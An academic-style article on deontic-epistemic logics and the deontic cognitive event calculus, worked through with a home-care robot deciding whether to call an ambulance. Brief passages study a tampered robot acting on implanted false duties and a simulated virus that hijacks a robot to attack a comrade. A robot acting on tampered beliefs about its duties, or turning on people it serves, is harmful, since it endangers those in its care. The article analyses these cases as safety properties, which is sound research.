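# Deontic-epistemic logics for the emergency obligations of autonomous agents

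## What is an emergency obligation, and why does its logic need belief and time?

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, and epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. A deontic-epistemic logic uses operators from both, so that a single formula can link what an agent believes or knows to what it ought to do. Georg Henrik von Wright established deontic and epistemic logic as formal subjects in 1951, after Ernst Mally's isolated attempt at a logic of "ought" in 1926. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) then gave epistemic logic the kind of semantics it still uses. In 2005, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan noted in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* that there had been relatively little work on combining the two. By 2012, there were several frameworks, which Baskent, Olde Loohuis and Parikh surveyed in *On knowledge and obligation*.

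Emergencies are hard for any such logic because an agent has to act before it can be sure of the facts. Sorell's *Emergencies and Politics* defines an emergency as a situation, often unforeseen, that carries a risk of serious harm or loss that only fast, decisive action can prevent or limit. *Making Sense of 'Public' Emergencies* (Tanguay-Renaud, 2009) gives almost the same definition. An emergency obligation arises when serious harm is near, the time to act is short, and an agent is in a position to help.

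Such obligations tend to override others. Tanguay-Renaud notes that people cite emergencies to explain why they broke promises or ran red lights. Sorell goes further and argues that when a life is at stake and there is no other way to save it, lying, stealing or violence can become permissible and sometimes obligatory, other things being equal, which they are not if the rescuer negligently caused the danger. He also describes how societies "domesticate" the more familiar emergencies with rehearsed routines such as fire drills and ambulance procedures. A rule in a robot's program is a routine of this sort, which somebody writes in advance and has to state when it applies.

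### A robot hears a thud

In this constructed example, a home-care robot hears a thud from the next room at 10:00 and comes to believe that the resident has collapsed. It ought to call an ambulance by 10:02. But she has given it a standing instruction not to contact outsiders without her consent, and she has not consented to this call. In a variant, the robot hears exactly the same sound and forms the same belief, but the resident has only dropped a box.

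Let *e* stand for "the resident has collapsed" and *c* for "the robot calls an ambulance". Whether the variant contains an emergency depends on whether "risk" in the definition is judged by the facts or by the evidence. The resident is not in fact at risk, but a thud in the home of someone frail may be enough evidence of risk to count as an emergency. The logics avoid this ambiguity by using *e* for the fact and an operator on *e* for what the robot takes to be the fact. In a believed emergency, the robot takes *e* to be true, whether or not it is.

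### Standard deontic logic

The simplest system has one deontic operator, O, read "it ought to be that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives its axioms, on top of ordinary propositional logic, as follows:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional ought to hold and so ought its antecedent, then so ought its consequent.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is obligatory together with its opposite.
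- A rule: if p is a theorem, so is Op.

Permission and prohibition are defined in terms of O. An act is permitted if omitting it is not obligatory (Pp is short for ¬O¬p), and forbidden if omitting it is obligatory (Fp is short for O¬p).

The semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of worlds that are ideal relative to it, and Op is true at a world if p holds in all of its ideal worlds. This set is never empty, so D is valid. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to hold in some ideal world, which is impossible. Op → p is not an axiom, because agents sometimes break their obligations.

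The robot's instruction is O¬c and its emergency duty is Oc, and D makes the two inconsistent. Dropping D does not help much, because in every system of this family a single conflict of that form makes everything both obligatory and forbidden, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out. The obvious repair is to make the emergency duty conditional, which the language can express as either e → Oc or O(e → c).

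Neither works. The reason comes from an example that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. Their most literal translation, with *g* for going and *t* for telling, is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. The first two formulas give Ot by axiom K, the last two give O¬t by ordinary logic, and these contradict each other by axiom D. Rewriting sentence 3 as O(¬g → ¬t), to match sentence 2, makes it follow from Og alone, because Jones goes in every ideal world and the conditional is trivially true there. Rewriting sentence 2 as g → Ot instead makes it follow from ¬g alone.

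Both faults also arise in the care robot case. Presumably, the resident has not collapsed in any ideal world, so O(e → c) and O(e → ¬c) are both true simply because *e* is false in all of those worlds. In the box variant, e → Oc and e → O¬c are likewise both true only because *e* is false. Chisholm's case involves wrongdoing, which an emergency need not, but the same problem arises because a collapse is also a departure from the ideal. A semantics based only on ideal worlds provides no guidance about what to do after such a departure.

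Logicians therefore added a conditional (or dyadic) operator. O(q/p) means "given p, it ought to be that q". In the semantics Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969, it is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. The unconditional Oq is the special case where p is always true. Both norms can then hold. In the best worlds overall, she is well and the robot does not call outsiders, so O¬c is true. In the best worlds where she has collapsed, the robot calls, so O(c/e) is also true.

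The drawback is that the robot may never get from the rule to the act. Detachment is the step from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one. Factual detachment goes from p and O(q/p) to Oq, and deontic detachment goes from Op and O(q/p) to Oq. Accepting both without restriction brings back Chisholm's contradiction. Factual detachment fails in Hansson's semantics. Even when she has collapsed and O(c/e) holds, Oc is false because it concerns the best worlds of all, where the robot does not call. A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can now alter it. James Forrester's 1984 example shows why. Given the rule "if he kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently", the fact that a man is going to kill his mother should not give him a duty to kill her gently, since he can still refrain. But nobody can undo a collapse that has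 already happened, so the duty to call does detach.

### What the robot cannot rule out

Whether or not the collapse is settled, it is behind a wall, and a machine cannot use a rule triggered by *e* if it has no direct access to *e*. The logic therefore needs epistemic operators.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains knowledge through the worlds an agent cannot tell apart. For example, Zoe can hear a hen clucking in the yard but cannot see the yard, and the dog never barks. She knows that there is a hen, because there is one in every world her information leaves open. She does not know whether there is also a dog, because only some of those worlds have one. Kp ("the agent knows that p") is true at a world if p is true at every world the agent cannot distinguish from it. Since no world is distinguishable from itself, whatever the agent knows is true (Kp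 → p, axiom T). On this picture the agent also knows what it knows (Kp → KKp, axiom 4) and knows when it does not know something (¬Kp → K¬Kp, axiom 5). Logicians call the resulting system S5.

Belief uses a narrower set of worlds, the ones the agent takes seriously. The actual world may not be among them, so axiom T is dropped. The weaker axiom D remains, which for belief says that an agent does not believe both p and ¬p. Axioms 4 and 5 also remain, and the logic is called KD45 after its axioms. Pacuit and colleagues build such an operator by sorting possible courses of events into nested spheres, from the most plausible outwards. An agent justifiably believes whatever holds in all the most plausible courses that fit what it has observed.

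At 10:00 the robot must consider two worlds, one in which she has collapsed and one in which a box has dropped, and it cannot tell them apart by sound. Ke is therefore false in both, so the robot does not know she has collapsed even when she has. But if a collapse is the more plausible explanation of the thud, Be is true in both worlds, although the belief is mistaken in the world with the dropped box. Any duty that depends only on the robot's beliefs must then be the same in both worlds.

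### Two times on one obligation

An obligation can have one time at which it is in force and another at which the act is due. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, you promise a friend on Monday to help her on Friday. It is true on Monday that you ought to turn up on Friday, and that if you do not, you ought to apologise when you meet her on Saturday. The robot's duty is in force from 10:00 and due by 10:02. The deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic built for artificial agents, includes both times in its obligation operator. Deadlines raise further questions, such as what happens to a duty after its deadline has passed.

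Beliefs need times too. Pacuit and colleagues give their agents a shared clock so that the logic can express that a doctor is unaware of an illness at 10 AM and knows of it at 11 AM. Adding times removes part of the robot's contradiction. At 9:59 it ought not to call. At 10:00, if she has collapsed, every world still possible contains the collapse, and in the best of those worlds the robot calls. "It ought not to call" and "it ought to call" are then true at different times, which axiom D allows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same argument against José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who treat Chisholm's puzzle by distinguishing "ideal" from "actual" obligations. It argues that the two obligations seem to be of one kind and to differ only in when they are in force. Removing the robot's contradiction this way relies on ranking a call above her privacy once she has collapsed. If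 her instruction keeps its full force at 10:00, adding times is not enough to resolve the conflict.

### Four claims that English runs together

"The robot ought to call if there's an emergency" can mean several things, and people slide between them easily.

| Claim | Formula | She has collapsed | She has dropped a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| There ought to be a call if there is an emergency | O(c/e) | Duty to call | No duty to call |
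| If the robot believes there is an emergency, it ought to call | O(c/Be) | Duty to call | Duty to call |
| The robot believes that it ought to call | B(Oc) | True | True, though the belief may be mistaken |
| The robot ought to find out | O(Ke ∨ K¬e) | Duty to look | Duty to look |

When she has collapsed, the first three claims all support a call, which is probably why people don't usually separate them in ordinary speech. They differ in the case of the dropped box. The fact-based rule O(c/e) is still true, but its condition fails, so the standing instruction applies and a call would breach it. Under the belief-based rule, the robot has a duty to call even though nothing is wrong. The robot's belief that it ought to call is false if duties depend on the facts and true if they depend on beliefs. In the second case the robot can work out its duty for itself, because in KD45 an agent that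 believes something also believes that it believes it.

The belief-based rule is harder to express than its formula suggests. Pacuit and colleagues rank courses of events in a story about a doctor, and their values also fit the robot's case: 2 if she is well and the robot does not call, 1 if she is well and it calls, 1 if she has collapsed and it calls, and 0 if she has collapsed and it does not. On this ranking O(c/e) is true, because calling is better than not calling when she has collapsed. But among the worlds where the robot *believes* that she has collapsed, the best is the one where the belief is false and the robot does nothing, with value 2. Hansson's semantics therefore makes O(c/Be) false and O(¬c/Be) true, so a robot that believes she has collapsed ought not to call, which is absurd. John Horty found a similar fault in a gambling case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy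 retells. An agent can keep five dollars or stake them for a chance of five more. The best world is the one where the agent bets and wins, so under a rule based only on the best worlds, the agent should bet. In both cases, the best world depends partly on luck, which the agent cannot control.

Pacuit and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the act separately in each course of events that the agent has not ruled out. An act is good at a given point if every best continuation from that point includes it. The agent has a "default obligation", which it can lose on learning more, if it justifiably believes that the act is good. After the thud, the robot takes seriously only courses of events that include a collapse. The best continuation of each contains a call, so the default obligation holds in both variants. Their formula has belief on the outside, as does the formula for the robot's belief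 that it ought to call, but they can read theirs as a duty because the agent believes only that the act is good, and the obligation arises from that belief.

The obligation to find out raises a puzzle, which Lennart Åqvist published in 1967 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* sets out. A bank is being robbed, and the guard ought to know it. Knowledge implies truth, so there is a robbery in every ideal world where the guard knows of one. In standard deontic logic, it follows that the bank ought to be robbed. By the same reasoning, "the robot ought to know that she has collapsed" would imply that she ought to have collapsed. Hulstijn's *Need to Know* avoids this by requiring the agent to know the answer to a question rather than a particular fact. The table's formula follows that idea by requiring the robot to know *whether* she has collapsed.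 This implies only that she ought either to have collapsed or not, which is harmless.

Li, in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*, keeps "ought to know that" but adds the condition that nobody has an obligation to know what is false. Adding this condition as an axiom to standard deontic logic with a fairly ordinary logic of knowledge has the unwanted consequence that agents already know everything they ought to know. Li avoids this by treating knowledge as true belief and applying the "ought" only to the belief, while the truth of what is believed depends on the actual facts. On that account, the robot has no duty to know of a collapse when she has only dropped a box. It may still have a duty to check, provided that checking leaves time to call by 10:02.

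### Where the emergency goes in the formula

None of these formulas contains an operator meaning "it is an emergency that". In the conditional logic, the emergency is the condition *e*. In the system of Pacuit and colleagues, it is an event, the patient vomiting, together with a ranking that then puts courses of events with treatment highest. Their language has operators for time, knowledge, the results of actions and good actions, but none for emergencies. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) applies a logic of Horty's to Intel's proposed safety rules for self-driving cars. There too, a dangerous situation appears either as the condition of an obligation or in the values of possible futures. In one case, a car is behind a slower one. Staying in lane ranks above overtaking through oncoming traffic, but once the car has pulled out, the futures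 in which it returns to its lane rank highest.

Different parts of the model represent the different marks of an emergency. The ranking represents the harm, the gap between the two times represents the shortage of time, and the list of available acts represents the ability to help. Pacuit and colleagues assume that agents always know which acts they can perform. They point out that during a possible power cut, this assumption covers flipping the switch but not turning on the light. Similarly, the robot's act in the model should be dialling for an ambulance, since the robot cannot be sure that one will come.

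Nothing in this formalism is specific to emergencies. In the system of Pacuit and colleagues, only the order of the values matters, not their size, so a collapsed resident and a wilting plant can produce exactly the same duty. They leave it to "an ethicist (or perhaps a court)" to say why one course of events ranks above another.

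## How does the deontic cognitive event calculus turn a believed emergency into an intention to act?

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) consists of a formal language and a list of proof rules, one of which derives an intention from an agent's beliefs and obligations. Unlike Hansson's conditional logic, which finds duties by ranking worlds, DCEC does not use worlds. Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues at the Rensselaer AI & Reasoning (RAIR) Lab built it so that machines could reason about duties and about what other agents think. It belongs to a family of logics that Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord started in 2008 with a treatment of the false-belief task, a test of whether a child understands that someone else can be wrong. DCEC has several published versions. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) lists the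 rules that later versions mostly follow.

### Events, facts and times

Every term in the language has a type, called a "sort". The main sorts are agents, moments, events, action types and fluents. A fluent is a state of affairs that can hold at some times and not others, such as the resident being on the floor. An action type, such as calling an ambulance, is abstract, and action(r, call) is the particular event of the robot *r* calling one.

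The part of DCEC that deals with physical change is the event calculus, an older first-order logic. Its main predicates are:

- happens(x, t): event x happens at moment t.
- holds(f, t): fluent f holds at t.
- initiates(x, f, t) and terminates(x, f, t): if x happens at t, it starts or ends f.
- clipped(t1, f, t2): some event between t1 and t2 ends f.

Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, connect these with three axioms. First, a fluent that holds initially still holds at t unless something has clipped it. Second, if an event initiates a fluent at t1, the fluent holds at any later t2 unless something has clipped it in between. Third, a fluent is clipped between two moments if and only if an event that terminates it happens between them. Suppose time moves in one-minute steps and the resident falls at 9:59. The fall initiates the fluent *down*,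 and because nobody helps her up, holds(down, 10:00) follows. The same follows for 10:01, 10:02 and each later minute until an event terminates *down*.

In this notation, *e* ("the resident has collapsed") becomes holds(down, 10:00), and *c* ("the robot calls an ambulance") becomes happens(action(r, call), 10:02). The obligation operator takes a single time for the act, so "by 10:02" must be written as "at 10:02".

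### Operators for mental states and duties

The mental operators each take an agent, a time and a formula:

- P(a, t, φ): at t, agent a perceives that φ.
- K(a, t, φ): at t, a knows that φ.
- B(a, t, φ): at t, a believes that φ.
- I(a, t, φ): at t, a intends that φ.

The calculus also has operators for desire, communication and common knowledge. The obligation operator O(a, t, φ, χ) means "at time t, if φ holds, agent a ought to bring about χ", where χ is an act, or the omission of an act, at a time specified separately from t.

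Besides the rule about intentions, four rules matter most. Perceiving something implies knowing it (R1), knowing it implies believing it (R2), and whatever an agent knows is true (R4). The last of the four, R_B, closes belief under proof, so if an agent believes some formulae at one moment and they imply φ, it believes φ at that moment and at every later one. A matching rule covers knowledge.

Treating "believes" and "knows" as ordinary predicates, like "holds", can produce a contradiction from consistent statements. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show this with a murder case. An investigator knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. She does not know that the killer is Moe. In fact, Moe is the owner of the knife. These three statements are consistent, but ordinary first-order logic lets us replace a name with another name for the same thing. Replacing "the owner of the knife" with "Moe"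 in the first statement gives "she knows that the killer is Moe", which contradicts the second.

An operator avoids this because the rule for equal terms does not apply inside it. The RAIR Lab also says that the same thing happens if belief is made a fluent, and that more elaborate encodings in first-order logic all seem to fail too. This slightly overstates the case, because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves describe a method that works. They write out the whole proof system inside first-order logic, but find this extremely slow.

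### From belief to intention

The rule that matters most for emergencies is R14 in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. It has three premises:

- B(a, t, φ): the agent believes that the condition holds.
- B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)): it believes that it has an obligation to bring about χ under that condition.
- O(a, t, φ, χ): it really does have that obligation.

The conclusion is K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)), meaning that the agent knows it intends χ. Since whatever it knows is true, the agent does intend χ.

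For the care robot, let *h* stand for happens(thud, 10:00). The whole derivation then takes nine lines.

| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(r, 10:00, h) | Premise: the robot hears the thud |
| 2 | K(r, 10:00, h) | Line 1 and R1 |
| 3 | B(r, 10:00, h) | Line 2 and R2 |
| 4 | B(r, 10:00, h → e) | Premise: the robot takes such a thud to mean a collapse |
| 5 | B(r, 10:00, e) | Lines 3 and 4 and R_B |
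| 6 | O(r, 10:00, e, c) | Premise: the robot's duty if she collapses |
| 7 | B(r, 10:00, O(r, 10:00, e, c)) | Premise: the robot believes it has this duty |
| 8 | K(r, 10:00, I(r, 10:00, c)) | Lines 5, 6 and 7 and R14 |
| 9 | I(r, 10:00, c) | Line 8 and R4 |

(R1 and R2 are statements of common knowledge, so strictly each use of them takes two more small steps.)

Somebody has to supply lines 4, 6 and 7, because the calculus does not produce them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also supplied an obligation by hand in their trolley problem simulations, where they told the agent that it had to save two people. They say that ideally the agent would work out this obligation from more basic premises.

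### Changing one premise at a time

If the resident has only dropped a box, all nine lines still hold. Both *e* and *h* → *e* are false, but each occurs only inside a belief or as the condition of the duty, so a false alarm produces the same intention as a real collapse. The mistake has to enter at line 4, not line 1. In this calculus, perceiving implies knowing and knowing implies truth, so nobody can perceive a collapse that has not happened. A faulty camera image of her lying on the floor could not count as perception. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) adds an extension in which perception yields only a strong belief, because what an agent perceives may be an illusion.

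Now suppose that someone has tampered with the robot, and it falsely believes that it ought to unlock the front door whenever she collapses. Even if it also believes that she has collapsed, no intention to unlock the door follows, because the third premise of R14 requires the obligation to exist. The robot therefore acts on false beliefs about the facts but not on false beliefs about its duties.

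This seems like a good safety property, but it depends on who checks the third premise. The robot reasons from its beliefs, so it cannot tell a real duty from an imaginary one. Suppose it also believes that it has the two beliefs. It then believes all three premises of R14, and by R_B it believes that it knows that it intends to unlock the door. The calculus does not derive the intention itself, but a program that acts on the robot's beliefs about its intentions would still unlock the door. The property prevents this only if the designers keep the list of genuine duties where tampering with the robot's beliefs cannot change it.

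The second premise also fails if the care agency has changed the robot's duties but the update has not reached the robot. The robot then has an obligation that it does not believe it has, so no intention follows.

R_B produces a contradiction when the robot learns that it was wrong. At 10:01 it learns that there was no collapse, so it now believes ¬*e*. But R_B carries every belief forward, so it still believes *e*. A contradiction implies everything, and the robot's beliefs are closed under proof, so it now believes everything, including that the house is on fire and that a pipe has burst. For each duty it really has, it therefore believes both the condition and the duty. By R14 it intends to evacuate the house, shut off the water and do whatever else its emergency rules require. In the extension by Bringsjord and colleagues, graded beliefs persist only if nothing implies that the agent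 has given them up.

### Between the intention and the act

R14 does not give the robot an unconditional duty to call. DCEC has no rule of detachment, so O(r, 10:00, e, c) and *e* together imply nothing more about duty, even when she really has collapsed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their two-part operator blocks the standard contradictions of deontic logic. In Chisholm's case it does so because the calculus never derives the two clashing duties to tell and not to tell. As a result, if the robot called about a dropped box, the calculus implies only that it intended to call, and does not settle whether it did its duty or breached her instruction.

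R13, rather than R14, connects the robot's intention to call with the act of calling. It says that if an agent intends to do something, it perceives itself doing it. Perceiving implies knowing, and knowing implies truth, so the act happens. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) acknowledges that this leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions.

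This omission is serious for emergencies, because phone lines fail and motors jam. It also brings back a contradiction in Chisholm's case. Suppose Jones has, and believes he has, an unconditional duty to help his neighbours, which DCEC can express with a condition that is always true. By R14 he intends to go, and by R13 he goes. But in the story he does not go. An agent in this calculus always fulfils a duty if it correctly believes it has the duty and believes the duty's condition holds.

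That is hard to reconcile with another use of the calculus. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) presents the lab's earlier work on akrasia, or weakness of will, in which an agent believes it ought to do one thing but does another because it wants to. R13 and R14 together make akrasia impossible when the duty is real and due at once.

In one simulation, Bello and colleagues handle the step more carefully by adding a rule that an agent carries out an intended act only if it is not busy with a different one. Their robot has an obligation to help injured comrades. A virus stays dormant until the robot finds an injured comrade and forms the intention to help, then takes over the robot's actions and makes it attack the comrade, whom it can push over a ledge into a lava pit. The robot has the right intention but cannot act on it. Another rule infers intentions from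 acts whose effects the agent knows, so the robot also counts as intending the harm, which Bello and colleagues regard as absurd. In a second run, rules for self-monitoring and self-control defeat the takeover.

Two duties can also lead to incompatible intentions. The resident's standing instruction becomes O(r, 10:00, n, ¬c), where *n* means that she has not consented to the call. The robot believes *n* and has this duty, so by R14 it intends not to call, while also intending to call. No rule forbids this combination, and the result depends on how each version words R13. In the 2018 version, R13 applies to anything an agent intends, so it follows that the call both happens and does not happen, and from this contradiction everything is provable. In the 2017 and 2024 versions, R13 applies to acts but not to omissions, so the call goes ahead because the instruction is a prohibition, not because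 anyone has judged it less important.

### How the published versions differ

| Version | Marks beliefs about oneself | Allows duties to omit an act | What follows from an intention to act later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues | Yes | No | The act happens at the moment of intending |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | No | Yes | The act happens at the moment of intending |
| Govindarajulu and colleagues | No | Yes | Whatever the agent intends comes true |
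| Bringsjord and colleagues | No | Yes | The act happens at its planned time |

The last column shows what R13 implies when read literally together with R1 and R4. In the two oldest versions in the table, a robot that intends at 10:00 to call at 10:02 perceives itself calling at 10:00. The 2024 version, which renumbers R14 as I14, corrects the time, but the robot perceives at 10:00 a call it has not yet made.

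The marker for oneself, written a∗, goes back to a puzzle from the philosopher John Perry. Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper who was making a mess, until he realised that the torn bag was in his own trolley. He had believed all along that some shopper was making a mess, but he acted only when he thought "I am making a mess". In Bello and colleagues' version of R14, the agent must believe that *it itself* has the obligation, and it concludes that it itself intends the act. If a duty roster states that unit 7 must answer alarms, and the care robot does not know that it is unit 7, this rule gives it no intention to answer. The later versions keep a∗ in the notation for actions but not in R14, so they cannot distinguish a robot's belief about a robot called *r* from its belief about itself.

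Two differences between the lists involve faults that would matter in an emergency. Bello and colleagues include a rule, R15, that lets equivalent conditions replace each other in an obligation. Read literally, the rule requires only that the conditions have the same truth value. In the box variant, "she has collapsed" and "the house is on fire" are both false and therefore equivalent, so the rule turns a duty to evacuate if there is a fire into a duty to evacuate if she has collapsed. The formula *e* → O*c* caused a similar problem in standard deontic logic. The 2017 and 2024 lists omit R15.

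The other fault is in a list of rules in Bringsjord and Giancola's 2019 slides. Under one rule, an agent that believes φ also believes ψ whenever "if φ then ψ" is true, even if the agent doesn't believe that conditional. But "if φ then ψ" is true whenever ψ is, so an agent with any belief would believe every truth, and the robot would know of every collapse without hearing anything. The same slides reproduce a list from the earlier akrasia work, in which the rule requires the agent to believe the conditional too. Bello and colleagues also require this.

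### Meaning without possible worlds

In the logics of the previous section, "the robot believes that she has collapsed" means that she has collapsed in every world the robot considers possible. In DCEC, the operators get their meaning from proof rules instead of from possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* traces this approach to Gerhard Gentzen, who remarked that the rules for introducing a logical word define it and that the rules for using it follow from them. For example, "and" is defined by the rule that one may join two sentences with it after proving both, so one may infer either sentence from the result. The RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* describes the general method, which starts with a logic that has a language, inference rules and a formal semantics, adds operators for mental states, and removes the semantics, rewriting any part of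 it worth keeping as inference rules.

In *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus* (2019), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that possible worlds are not cognitively realistic and do not easily represent the justification that knowledge requires. They accept possible worlds for necessity and possibility. Bello and colleagues add that natural deduction resembles how people reason, and that possible worlds produce odd models of belief and intention. Bringsjord and colleagues go further, citing a 1985 proof by Bringsjord that such structures are mathematically impossible.

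The point about justification seems to be the strongest of these, because a proof is a kind of justification and a set of worlds is not. The appeal to realism is weaker. R_B and its counterpart for knowledge give DCEC's agents every consequence of what they believe or know, and possible-worlds agents share this feature, which is one of their least realistic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that humans are not like this and suggest that the rules suit organisations and other deliberate reasoners. The impossibility proof can at most count against treating worlds as complete descriptions of reality. A logic of belief needs only a set of points with some sentences true at each, and such models plainly exist, including the two-world model of the thud.

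The main objection to doing without models is that the rules become hard to prove consistent. Logicians usually prove consistency by describing a structure in which every rule leads from truths to truths. Since no contradiction is true in the structure, the rules cannot prove one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that any new operator is acceptable in DCEC as long as it has appropriate inference rules, but badly chosen rules can make a logic inconsistent. In 1960, Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules that together allow any statement to be proved from any other: from p, infer "p tonk q", and from "p tonk q", infer q.

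DCEC has had a problem of this kind, but only because of a misprint. R10 in the 2017 list should be the rule that if several premises together imply φ, then assuming them one after another also leads to φ. The printed formula ends instead in an unrelated ψ, which can stand for any formula, so the rule as printed makes every formula provable. Bello and colleagues print the same formula, but the 2024 list has the correct one. Trying to build a model of the rules would have exposed the error immediately.

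A simple way to show that the bare rules of the 2024 list are consistent is to delete every operator for perceiving, knowing, believing, intending, saying and common knowledge, and to read O(a, t, φ, χ) as "if φ, then χ". Every rule then becomes a valid step of ordinary logic. R14, for example, becomes the step from φ and "if φ, then χ" to χ. A contradiction in the calculus would therefore be a contradiction in ordinary logic. But this method erases the difference between a believed emergency and a real one. It turns "she has not collapsed, but the robot believes she has" into the contradiction "she has not collapsed, and she has". Proving that the story of a false alarm is consistent requires a structure in which beliefs and facts can differ.

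Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied such structures in 2019 for a small fragment that has belief but no times, quantifiers or obligations. A structure consists of a set of formulae, which represents the facts, and a function that gives each agent a structure of its own. A plain sentence is true in a structure if it can be proved from the facts, and B(*a*, φ) is true if φ is true in *a*'s structure. In the box variant, the outer facts include ¬*e* and the robot's structure contains *e*. "She has not collapsed" and "the robot believes she has" are both true, so they are consistent. The robot's structure contains further structures for what it believes other agents believe. They prove that one rule of inference, resolution, which infers "p or s" from "p or q" and "not q or s", preserves truth in these structures, both outside and inside beliefs.

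This is a good answer, but it gives up part of the original position. The structures serve as models, with sets of formulae in place of worlds. Soundness and completeness theorems for more operators were left to future work, and in 2024 Bringsjord and colleagues still treated both properties as beyond the scope of their paper and referred readers to earlier publications.

Obligation is the hardest operator to define. On Gentzen's view, introduction rules define an operator, and the 2017 and 2024 lists give none for obligation. The 2019 proposal, presented as only "sort of" a solution, defines O(a, φ, ψ) as B(a, φ) → K(a, I(a, ψ)), which means that if the agent believes φ, it knows that it intends ψ. A conditional is true whenever its first part is false, so before the thud, when the robot does not believe that she has collapsed, it has an obligation to call if she collapses and an equal obligation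 to ignore her. If the robot believes that she has collapsed but does not intend to call, the conditional is false, so the robot has no obligation to call.

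## Does an agent have a duty to help if it does not know of the emergency?

In DCEC, a duty exists if somebody has written it into the premises, and the robot's beliefs determine only whether it forms an intention. A robot that never heard the thud would still have its duty to call if the resident collapses. Pacuit and colleagues instead make the duty depend on what the agent knows, because nobody can expect a doctor to treat a patient she does not know is ill.

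### Histories and good acts

A global history is the sequence of all relevant events, one for each tick of a clock that every agent can read. An agent's local history contains the events it observed, with a tick in place of each event it missed. In the main example, Sam vomits and his daughter Ann tells their neighbour Uma, who is a doctor. Uma then treats him. Uma does not see Sam vomit, so her local history begins with a tick, followed by Ann's message. Ann's local history begins with the vomiting, followed by the message.

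An agent cannot distinguish two global histories at a given time if its local history up to then is the same in both. What it knows therefore depends on which histories are possible, a set that Pacuit and colleagues call the protocol. If Ann reports an illness only when it has happened, Uma knows about the vomiting once she gets Ann's message, but if Ann lies in some possible histories, Uma knows only that Ann reported it.

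Every complete history has a number as its value, and all the agents share these values. The numbers have to meet two conditions. The continuations of any point must include some with the highest value, and two histories that agree for long enough must have values that are close together. Two definitions follow:

- G(a), read "a is good", is true at a point in a history if a is the next event in every best continuation from that point.
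- Agent i has a knowledge-based obligation to do a if K_i G(a) is true and a is an act that only i can do.

Each act belongs to one agent by definition, so "Uma turns on the light" and "Sam turns on the light" are different acts, and only Uma can do the first. The requirement that only i can do the act can therefore be met even when other people could also turn on the light. An agent is permitted to do an act if at least one best continuation includes it.

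### Four medical cases

| Case | Formula | Who has a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill and nobody has told Uma | ¬K_Uma G(treat) | Uma does not |
| Ann knows that Sam is ill and tells Uma | K_Ann G(tell), then K_Uma G(treat) | Ann, then Uma |
| Mary has a heart attack in hospital | K_Uma G(treat), which the hospital must ensure at every moment | The hospital |
| Uma is about to give a drug to a patient, and only nurse Rebecca knows he is allergic to it | B_Uma G(drug) and K_Rebecca G(tell) | Uma, by default, and Rebecca |

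Before Ann's message, Uma cannot distinguish histories in which Sam is ill from histories in which he is well. Treating him is better than not treating him if he is ill, but worse if he is well, because offering treatment to a healthy man would embarrass her. Treating him is in fact good, but she does not know this, so she has no duty to treat him. The message rules out the histories in which he is well. Treatment is best in all the remaining histories, so she now has that duty.

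The values that Pacuit and colleagues assign do not quite support this proof. As in the earlier care robot example, but with treatment in place of the call, a history in which Sam falls ill is worth 1 if Uma ever treats him and 0 if she never does. Treating him next week is then worth as much as treating him now, so some best continuations delay the treatment and G(treat) is false even when he is ill. Pacuit and colleagues also allow a looser reading on which the act only has to happen eventually, but then Uma can wait as long as she likes without breaching her duty. The values also violate the condition about histories that agree for a long time, because a history in which she never treats him (value 0) can agree for a thousand years with one in which she eventually does (value 1).

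Both faults disappear if each moment of untreated illness lowers the value of the history, with later moments lowering it less. A model of an emergency needs something like this anyway, because the harm from delay makes an emergency urgent.

Ann's duty depends on what Uma will do. Once Sam has vomited, the best continuations all include treatment, and if Uma treats Sam only when someone tells her, they all include Ann's message too. Ann knows this, so she has a duty to send the message. She would have no such duty if she had good reason to think Uma would ignore her. Pacuit and colleagues rule out this possibility by assuming "common knowledge of ethicality", which means that every agent's preferences match the shared values, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

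The protocol builds in the assumption by leaving out histories in which Uma knows that Sam is ill but does not treat him. However, the proof of Uma's duty needs those histories, because it compares treating Sam with not treating him after the message. The proof of Ann's duty also fails if Uma might treat Sam on a hunch, because some best continuations then contain no message, and Ann has no duty to send one.

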